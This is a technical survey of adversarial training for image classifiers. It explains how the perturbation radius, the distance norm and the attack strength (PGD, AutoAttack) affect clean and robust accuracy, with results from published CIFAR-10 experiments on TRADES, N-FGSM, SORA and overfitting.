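# Adversarial training and the choice of perturbation radius: fixed-radius training, ACET, RATIO and adaptive certified training

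## The perturbation radius and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters its input. Before each update of the network's weights, an algorithm searches near every training example for an altered version that raises the network's error. The update then fits the network to the altered versions with their original labels. The perturbation radius, usually written ε (epsilon), is the farthest an altered version may lie from the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, which is to choose the weights that minimise the worst error within the radius. Most later work builds on this paper.

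Adversarial training requires choosing a perturbation radius. The simplest method uses one radius for every training example, while others fit a separate radius to each. Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training (ACET) searches within a radius around inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution) searches around both these inputs and those that do belong to a class. A larger radius covers more of the changes an attacker might make, but it also makes the training problem harder. A common claim is that too large a radius weakens the model against other attacks.

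Most of the experiments use small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship and frog.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A network can classify ordinary images almost perfectly and still fail on nearly identical ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% of the same digits after a simple one-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had 96.2% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack.

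Suppose that x is an image with correct class y. An altered image z is an adversarial example if it lies within the allowed distance of x and the classifier gives the highest score to a class other than y. Augustin and colleagues also require that an all-knowing judge would still put z in class y without hesitation, a condition that many definitions leave unstated. At a small radius this condition holds automatically, because imperceptible pixel changes cannot turn a frog into a ship. At a large radius it can fail, and then the classifier's new answer may be correct.

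A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, as when a malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, including the network's weights (the "white-box" setting), because a defence that depends on secrecy tends to fail once attackers learn the secret. Papers on image classifiers mostly use "threat model" to mean only the capabilities, which are the changes an attacker may make.

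The threat model also determines what counts as a failure. If the designers of a defence claim robustness only to changes of Euclidean length 1.5, Carlini and colleagues consider an attack that uses another kind of change to be useful research but not a break, because it falls outside the claim. They acknowledge that the usual threat models are narrow and match real threats poorly, but justify using them by arguing that a classifier that fails on small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail on realistic ones too.

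### Measuring distance: three norms

Distance between images needs a definition, and the choice matters a great deal. A norm turns a change, which is a long list of numbers, into a single size. Three norms dominate the literature:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

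The l_p ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε. With the l-infinity norm, the ball is a cube, since each value may move by up to ε independently.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Most papers scale these values to between 0 and 1. Common radii are then 8/255 (about 0.031) in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Some papers keep the original 0–255 scale and write the l-infinity radius as 8. The table gives the size of four possible changes in each norm.

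| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| Twenty-four values by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 12 |
| *Common radius* | *0.031* | *0.5* | *12* |

The first row is a corner of the l-infinity cube. Its l2 length is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius of 0.5. The second row changes a single value by the full l2 radius, which is half of that value's range and about sixteen times the l-infinity radius, so neither ball contains the other. The last two rows show that a change spread thinly over the image can stay within the l2 limit but exceed the l1 limit, and that a change concentrated on two dozen values can stay within the l1 limit but exceed both of the others.

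Radii in different norms are not comparable as numbers. The largest l-infinity cube that fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only 0.009, about 2.3/255, and an l2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the l-infinity cube of radius 8/255. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, note that the usual radii are chosen so that no ball contains another, because robustness in the larger ball would otherwise guarantee it in the smaller one. Robust accuracy means little unless the norm and radius are given. A network that Croce and Hein trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255 kept 48.1% accuracy under attack in that norm, 59.8% under l2 attacks at 0.5 and 7.7% under l1 attacks at 12.

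### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may change each input by up to a stated radius in a stated norm. The radius used in evaluation is the test radius, which can differ from the training radius.

Random trials are a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker searching deliberately might find it quickly. Computing the worst case exactly is usually infeasible too. It requires finding the maximum margin over the ball, where the margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one. If that maximum is below zero, the ball contains no adversarial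 example. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) point out in *Adaptive Certified Training* that finding the maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

Evaluators measure robustness with attacks and proofs. An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example. Finding one shows that the classifier fails on that input, but finding none doesn't show that it is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Published robust accuracies nearly always count these unresolved inputs as successes, so they are upper bounds on the true figure. A proof replaces the true margin with an upper bound that is easy to compute, for instance by passing intervals of possible values through the network. If this bound is below zero, the classifier is safe everywhere in the ball. Otherwise, the classifier may still be safe, because the bound may be loose. Certified accuracy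 counts only the inputs for which the proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on the true figure.

The two bounds are close for one MNIST network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Its developers had reported 96.38% under their own attacks, and the stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. Bounds this close depend on networks built to be provable; in 2019 Carlini and colleagues described verification of even modestly sized ordinary networks as often intractable. They also note that a proof covers only the particular test inputs checked and does not guarantee robustness on others.

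Both accuracies are all-or-nothing for each input. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as an undefended network's, because one surviving adversarial example per image is enough to count as a failure. That score is right for a determined attacker with full knowledge, but it leaves out much of the defence's benefit if the real attacker has to work harder for each attempt.

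Robustness can be evaluated by fixing a radius and searching for the highest loss inside it, or by searching for the smallest radius at which the model's answer changes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) argues that robust accuracy at one preset radius is often a bad measure, and that the smallest successful radius for each input carries more information. This radius varies between inputs because some lie closer to a class boundary than others. In practice, the search gives only an upper bound on the smallest radius because, like any attack, it may miss a smaller change that works.

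### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's error. In the l-infinity version a PGD step moves every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction, and then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range:

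x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_old))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps, using a radius of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale. A colour value of 100 in the original image can then range from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point in the ball, where this value might be 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 107. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would raise it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient is then negative, the third step lowers it to 106. All the other values change at the same time, each according to the sign of its own gradient, and none may leave the 0–255 range of a valid image.

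For l2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the accumulated change is longer than the radius, the projection shrinks every entry by the same factor. For example, if the change has a length of 0.6 and the radius is 0.5, each entry is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose clean accuracy was 87.3%, with several attacks at the same radius of 8. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Comparing two training radii with a weak attack may therefore reflect the attack's limitations rather than the networks' robustness.

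PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein trace many failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions. Researchers call the general problem, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them, gradient masking.

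Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step size of twice the radius, and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stalled.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the gap between the right class and a rival divided by a gap among the top scores. Rescaling the network's outputs leaves this ratio unchanged.
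- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published non-random defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence fell from 52.4% to 18.50%, and its results show why it helps to use varied attacks. FAB did not break any images, and the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

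AutoAttack soon became the standard measure of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench drew on more than 120 defence models and listed each one's AutoAttack accuracy beside its best known accuracy. Because AutoAttack is still an attack, its scores are only upper bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein themselves present it as a minimum test for a new defence. Liang and colleagues found that its default iteration limit usually stopped the search too early on a sample of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Its settings are also fixed, so it cannot replace an attack designed against a particular defence, which Carlini and colleagues regard as the most important part of any evaluation.

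### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

So far we have considered only whether a classifier predicts the right class. Classifiers also output a confidence, which matters most for inputs that belong to none of their classes. These are called out-distribution inputs, while in-distribution inputs are the kind the classifier is meant for. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, random noise and photographs of house numbers are out-distribution, but it still assigns them to one of its ten classes, such as frog or ship.

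A network produces a raw score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(f_k) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With three classes, it is about 67% for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and above 99.99% for scores of 20, 10 and 0. With ten classes and equal scores, it is 10%, which is the lowest possible value and a sensible one for an image that shows none of the classes. Conventional networks often have much higher confidence on out-distribution inputs, and an attacker can raise it further with a small change to the input. The worst-case AUC measures how well confidence still separates in-distribution inputs from out-distribution inputs after such an attack.

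ACET and ACERT are different methods with similar names. ACET, from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trains a network to have low confidence throughout a ball around each out-distribution input, but gives no guarantee about the trained network. ACERT, the Adaptive Certified Training of Nurlanov and colleagues, trains on in-distribution inputs and gives each the largest radius, up to a preset cap, at which correct classification can be proved.

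### Four meanings of "weaker against other attacks"

The claim that a larger training radius eventually weakens a model against other attacks can mean four things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

For a single network, shrinking the test radius in the same norm cannot lower robust accuracy, since every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. This does not settle which of two networks trained at different radii is more accurate at the same small test radius. Clean accuracy is the extreme case, with a test radius of zero. Augustin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at l2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5. The network trained at the larger radius had higher robust accuracy at a test radius of 0.5 (70.4% against 65.0%) but lower clean accuracy (90.8% against 94.0%), so the ranking of the two networks reverses at some test radius between 0 and 0.5.

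The attacker may switch to another norm, or to changes that no norm describes well, such as rotating the picture. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) includes an attack that adds artificial snow, using an optimiser to adjust the intensity of the flakes. Light snow adjusted in this way misleads the classifier more than heavy random snow does. Larger balls in one norm cover more of the balls in other norms, as the CIFAR-10 arithmetic implies, but experiments are needed to show whether training at a larger radius improves robustness to other attacks in practice, and to which ones.

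A perturbation ball can be large enough to contain images whose true class differs from the original's. If the ball around a picture of a 3 contains a picture that any person would read as an 8, training teaches the network to call that 8 a 3. An attacker can exploit this with an invariance attack, which changes the true class of an image within the ball while the network's answer stays the same. Ordinary robust accuracy cannot detect such an attack because it scores every image in the ball against the original label, so detecting one requires new human labels for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues also observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier could recover the original class.

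In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model works out whether a particular record was in its training data. In data poisoning, someone plants altered examples in the training set. Olivier and Raj mention that adversarial examples can help with both. But neither is an attempt to fool a trained classifier with a small change at test time, and Carlini and colleagues place backdoors, which an attacker can plant through poisoned data, outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. An l_p radius does not limit either attack, so the training radius could affect a model's exposure to them only through what training at that radius does to the model, such as how closely it fits individual training examples.

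## Adversarial training at one fixed radius

Standard adversarial training uses the same norm and radius for every training example. Developers usually choose the radius at which they plan to test the network, such as 8/255 in the l-infinity norm for CIFAR-10. In this section, radii for real images are in the l-infinity norm unless another norm is given.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

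min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image x, and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. E is the average over the training images and their labels y. The inner maximisation looks for the change to each image that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation looks for the weights that minimise the average of these worst losses. At ε = 0 no change is allowed, so this is ordinary training.

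The radius ε enters the objective only as the limit on the size of δ. For any fixed weights, raising ε cannot lower the worst-case loss, so the lowest average worst-case loss that training can reach stays the same or rises.

Training approximates the inner maximisation with PGD, and each update of the weights has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random change within the radius to each image.
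3. With the weights held fixed, run PGD to raise the loss on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, treating the altered images as constants.

The next batch needs a fresh search, because the weights have changed and old adversarial examples may no longer work. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks in this way to find out which choices matter. Their basic CIFAR-10 set-up used batches of 128 images, ten PGD steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255, and 200 passes through the training set, or about 78,000 updates. They found that using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement and that using fewer than seven often led to gradient masking.

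The search accounts for most of the computation. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes 11 of each per batch, compared with one of each for ordinary training.

### TRADES

The standard objective contains no term for unaltered images. A developer who wants a different balance between clean and robust accuracy can change the radius, but this also changes which attacks the network trains against. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the radius and sets the balance with a separate weight β:

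loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The search is now for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original image.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a frog probabilities of 90% for frog and 10% for ship, and the worst change within the radius moves these to 60% and 40%. Standard adversarial training uses only the altered image and has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. In TRADES, the first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With β = 6, a common setting for CIFAR-10, the total is 1.46, nearly all of it from the change in the output. With β = 1, the total is 0.33.

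The second term doesn't use the label. If the network classifies the frog as a ship with the same confidence before and after the change, the second term is zero and only the first term penalises the mistake. A higher β therefore shifts the emphasis of training from correct answers to stable ones.

In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, standard adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 reached 84.85% clean accuracy and 50.80% robust accuracy. TRADES at the same radius reached 82.74% and 51.91%, which is about two points lower in clean accuracy and one point higher in robust accuracy.

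The search method also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues kept the standard loss for updating the weights but used the KL divergence to search for perturbations, clean accuracy rose to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell to 48.53%. This is probably because the perturbation that changes the output most doesn't always increase the error most. If the network already misclassifies an image, that perturbation may even move the output towards the right class. Weakening the search in this way has much the same effect as reducing the radius.

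TRADES resembles training at a slightly larger radius. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and a default training radius of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD at several test radii.

| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |
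| TRADES | 69.05% | 61.16% | 45.87% | 32.59% | 20.05% |

TRADES is one to two points worse at the two smallest radii, level at 9/255, and two to three points better at the two largest.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable even for a learner with unlimited data. In an example invented for this report, two classes are equally likely and each input has 101 features. In the first class, one feature has a mean of 1 and the other 100 each have a mean of 0.1. In the second class, the means are −1 and −0.1. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

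A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_i, adds up the results, and chooses the first class if the total is positive. For an input from the first class, the total has a mean of Σ w_i μ_i and a standard deviation of √(Σ w_i²), where μ_i is the mean of feature i. The accuracy is Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Without an attacker, the best weights are proportional to the means. The ratio is then √(1² + 100 × 0.1²) = √2, which gives an accuracy of 92.1%. The strong feature contributes as much to the sum under the root as the hundred weak ones combined.

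An l-infinity attacker can shift every feature by ε at the same time. The worst attack on a first-class input lowers every feature that has a positive weight, which turns each mean μ_i into μ_i − ε. The best weights against this attacker are

w_i = max(μ_i − ε, 0)

A feature whose mean is smaller than ε gets no weight, because the attacker could make it point to the wrong class. An attack of size 0.05 removes 5% of the strong feature's mean but half of each weak feature's, so the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. At 0.1 the weights are 0.9 and 0, so the classifier ignores the weak features.

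The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier for each training radius.

| Training radius | No attack | Attack of 0.05 | Attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.8% | 78.7% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% |

For example, when the classifier is trained and attacked at 0.05, the attacked total has a mean of 0.95 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.1525 and a standard deviation of √1.1525. The mean divided by the standard deviation is 1.074, so the entry is Φ(1.074) = 85.8%.

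Training at 0.05 lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, while training at 0.1 lowers it by eight. Training at too large a radius also reduces robustness at smaller radii. Under an attack of 0.05, the classifier trained at 0.1 has 82.9% accuracy, lower than the classifier trained at 0.05 and even the one trained without any attack. The weak features still help against an attack of 0.05, but training at 0.1 has removed them. At test radii above about 0.08, the classifier trained at 0.1 is the most accurate of the three.

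Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the training radius grows. Between 0.1 and 1, a larger radius shrinks the one remaining weight without changing any of the classifier's decisions. At a radius of 1, the attacker can move both classes to the same mean, so no classifier can do better than chance against the attack.

These losses come entirely from the data distribution. The classifier has the exact means and best weights, so better optimisation or more examples could not remove them. Real networks learn from limited data with imperfect optimisation, and either can make the trade-off better or worse than in the example.

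### The trade-off in image classifiers

Gowal and colleagues tested slightly larger training radii while keeping the test radius at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.80% for networks trained at 8/255, 51.65% at 1.1 times that radius and 51.81% at 1.2 times. These gains are small but exceed the variation of 0.23 points between repeated runs of the baseline. Clean accuracy was 84.85%, 82.13% and 83.60% respectively, but these figures are harder to interpret because the baseline's clean accuracy varied by 1.20 points. Standard adversarial training at the larger radii nearly matched TRADES, whereas TRADES itself did not improve much with a larger radius. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this is because TRADES already controls the balance between robust and clean accuracy.

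Results differ at much larger radii. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained 18-layer networks at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, using fast methods that construct each altered image with a single gradient step. They tested all the networks at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for three of these methods.

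| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 80.58% / 48.12% | 71.46% / 50.23% | 63.18% / 46.46% |
| GradAlign | 81.90% / 48.14% | 73.29% / 50.60% | 61.30% / 46.67% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.62% / 47.08% | 78.11% / 46.43% | 75.42% / 45.63% |

With N-FGSM and GradAlign, robust accuracy at a test radius of 8/255 rises by about two points when the training radius increases from 8/255 to 12/255, then falls below its starting level at 16/255. With ZeroGrad, it falls slightly at each step. Clean accuracy falls much more. N-FGSM loses nine points at 12/255 and 17 at 16/255, while its robust accuracy never changes by more than four points. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that, considering both accuracies, every method they tested works best when the training and test radii are equal.

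The Gaussian example has the same decline at excessive radii, but its best training radius for a given attack is always the attack's own radius. Two features of real training may explain why a somewhat larger radius can help. The search often misses the worst change, so the effective radius is smaller than the nominal one. Networks are also less robust on new images than on their training images, and a larger training radius may leave some margin for this drop. Gowal and colleagues described the question of when to use larger radii as largely unexplored, and thought that answering it might be critical to understanding how robustness carries over to new images.

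Teymourian and colleagues trained four fast methods at radii from 4/255 to 16/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 48.22% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
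| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255, their table of radii repeats an AutoAttack result of 43.33%; the PGD figure here comes from their main CIFAR-10 results.)

They do not state the test radius for this experiment, but they almost certainly attacked each network at its own training radius. N-FGSM trained at 16/255 scores 29.23% here, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 46.46% for the same method and training radius when they attacked at 8/255. The fall in robust accuracy from left to right therefore partly reflects stronger attacks and is not by itself evidence that a larger training radius makes a network less robust.

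To separate the two effects, networks trained at one radius must be tested at several. Teymourian and colleagues did this for N-FGSM at their default training radius of 8/255. Its accuracy was 69.08% under attacks of 3/255, 61.35% at 5/255 and 14.21% at 17/255. Training at 16/255 roughly doubles the last figure, to 29.23% under an attack of nearly the same size. The midpoint of the first two figures suggests an accuracy of about 65% under an attack of 4/255, compared with 66.44% for the network trained at that radius. Doubling the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 therefore seems to lower accuracy under a 4/255 attack by about one point, while it lowers clean accuracy by eight points. These comparisons combine separate experiments, so a difference of one point could be noise.

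Augustin and colleagues trained l2 networks at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and the networks' ranking by clean accuracy again reverses when they are ranked by robust accuracy at the larger radius.

### Data, network size and robust-accuracy records

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy isn't fixed. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large collection of small web pictures to the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier to label the added images. At the same radius, clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93% and robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. At least part of the usual trade-off must therefore come from a shortage of data.

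The extra images have to resemble the original ones. When new sets were selected by how confidently a classifier assigned each image to one of the ten classes, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The larger sets included images that the classifier was less sure about, which were less likely to belong to any of the classes. With the extra images, training at 1.2 times the test radius improved robust accuracy by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.01 points without them. This fits the idea that a larger radius partly makes up for poor generalisation from limited data, but the 0.36-point gain is close to the variation between runs.

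Larger networks improved both clean and robust accuracy. Using a running average of the weights from successive updates, instead of only the last weights, raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points. Gowal and colleagues got their best result without extra data by combining TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a network of 267 million parameters. This network had a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with a previous record of 53.74%. With extra data, they raised the record from 59.53% to 65.88%. For l2 attacks of 128/255, or about 0.5, their networks reached a robust accuracy of 74.50% without extra data and 80.53% with it.

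These were the records in 2020, all with the same radius. Data, network size and training technique together raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 15 points, from 50.80% to 65.88%, whereas enlarging the training radius by up to 20% changed it by at most one point. Comparing two published networks with different training radii may therefore reveal little about the effect of the radius unless everything else matches.

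### Catastrophic overfitting

Ten-step PGD takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need only one step. The simplest is to train on FGSM examples. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the FGSM step would find the worst change exactly.

At larger radii, FGSM training can fail suddenly, often within a single pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues report one network, trained with a variant of FGSM at 8/255, that correctly classified 84.12% of unaltered test images, 92.10% of images altered by FGSM and 0.06% of images altered by ten-step PGD.

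FGSM places each altered image at one corner of the l-infinity cube. The network can lower its training loss by classifying that corner correctly while getting the points between it and the original image wrong. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has adapted to one size of change. When they tested an FGSM-trained network, its accuracy against FGSM was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the test radius, so the jump from 38% to 91% shows that FGSM was missing adversarial examples. PGD found them and reduced accuracy to below 0.2% at every radius tested.

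The gradient gives some warning of the collapse. Normally, the gradients at the start and end of the step point in similar directions. Before a collapse, the loss curves so strongly over the step that the two directions diverge. In one training run, Teymourian and colleagues saw this alignment begin to fall about 50 updates before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Measuring the alignment adds almost no computation, because training already computes nearly everything needed.

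A larger radius makes collapse more likely, since a single gradient has to approximate the loss over a longer distance. De Jorge and colleagues found a sharp threshold on CIFAR-10. Their 18-layer network, trained with FGSM, had 54.0% accuracy against AutoAttack when trained and tested at 6/255, and 0.0% at 8/255. The threshold depends on the network and the data. With a VGG-16 network, FGSM training worked at 8/255 and failed at 10/255. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, FGSM training worked at 4/255 and failed at 6/255.

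Random noise can prevent the collapse. An earlier method, RS-FGSM, starts each step from a random point within the radius and then clips the result back to within the radius. de Jorge and colleagues found that clipping removes part of the adversarial step, so their method, N-FGSM, leaves it out and uses more noise. It moves each value by a random amount of up to 2ε, then takes a full step of ε from there. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 might move to 114 through noise and then to 122 through the adversarial step. The altered images can lie up to three times the nominal radius from the originals, although much of that distance is random and does less harm than an adversarial change of the same size.

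N-FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting at every radius up to 24/255, but its accuracy declined steadily as the radius grew. At 20/255, clean accuracy was 51.63% and robust accuracy was 20.62%. At 24/255, these fell to 40.16% and 15.3%. De Jorge and colleagues saw little point in trying larger radii unless better methods became available. The noise level must also be chosen carefully, since a larger network needed twice the usual amount of noise at 16/255.

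Teymourian and colleagues report several collapses. MultiGrad, which changes a value only if the gradients from several random starts agree on the direction, works at 12/255, but its robust accuracy falls to 0.00% at 16/255. de Jorge and colleagues found the same failure when they trained it at 16/255 and tested it at 8/255. ATAS, which gives each training example its own step size, drops from 41.91% at 8/255 to 12.08% at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 9.60 points across runs. Clean accuracy stays high in both cases, and MultiGrad's is higher at 16/255 than at 12/255. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, or accuracy under FGSM, would miss these collapses.

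SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates the curvature of the loss and shortens its steps when the curvature is high. It then varies the step size at random across the values of the image, so that the network cannot adapt to a single size of change. It does not collapse at any of the four radii. At 16/255, its robust accuracy is two points lower than N-FGSM's, but its clean accuracy is six points higher. Its advantage over N-FGSM is clearer on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. With the settings recommended for each method and a radius of 8/255, SORA had an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.54% and N-FGSM 1.90%. Ten-step PGD training did better than both, at 50.70%.

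Catastrophic overfitting can be mistaken for a general effect of large radii. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the training radius of RS-FGSM from 8/255 to 12/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.08% to 0.0%. The failure came from the way RS-FGSM builds its training images, because N-FGSM improved over the same range, from 48.12% to 50.23%. Studies that compare training radii need a search for adversarial examples that works at every radius, and a strong attack to confirm that it does. Even a few PGD steps may not be enough, since training with two steps also collapsed at larger radii.

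### Robust overfitting

Training with a thorough search has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, and its robust accuracy peaked at the 108th pass.

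N-FGSM also shows robust overfitting when training continues for long enough. On a long schedule at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.48% for the best version of the network and 36.56% for the final one. Clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.18% over the same period, so robust overfitting can go unnoticed if only clean accuracy is tracked. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network keeps much of its robustness.

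The usual remedy is early stopping. Gowal and colleagues regularly measured robust accuracy on 1,024 images held out from both the training and test sets, and kept the weights that scored highest. Averaging the weights made it easier to stop at a good time, because robust accuracy then stayed near its peak for about 25 passes through the training data.

Robust overfitting also depends on the radius. Wei and colleagues trained networks at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and found that the decline after the peak was more severe at larger radii and relatively mild at 2/255. They explain this by dividing what a network learns into class-specific features, which indicate one class, and cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, indicate either an automobile or a truck.

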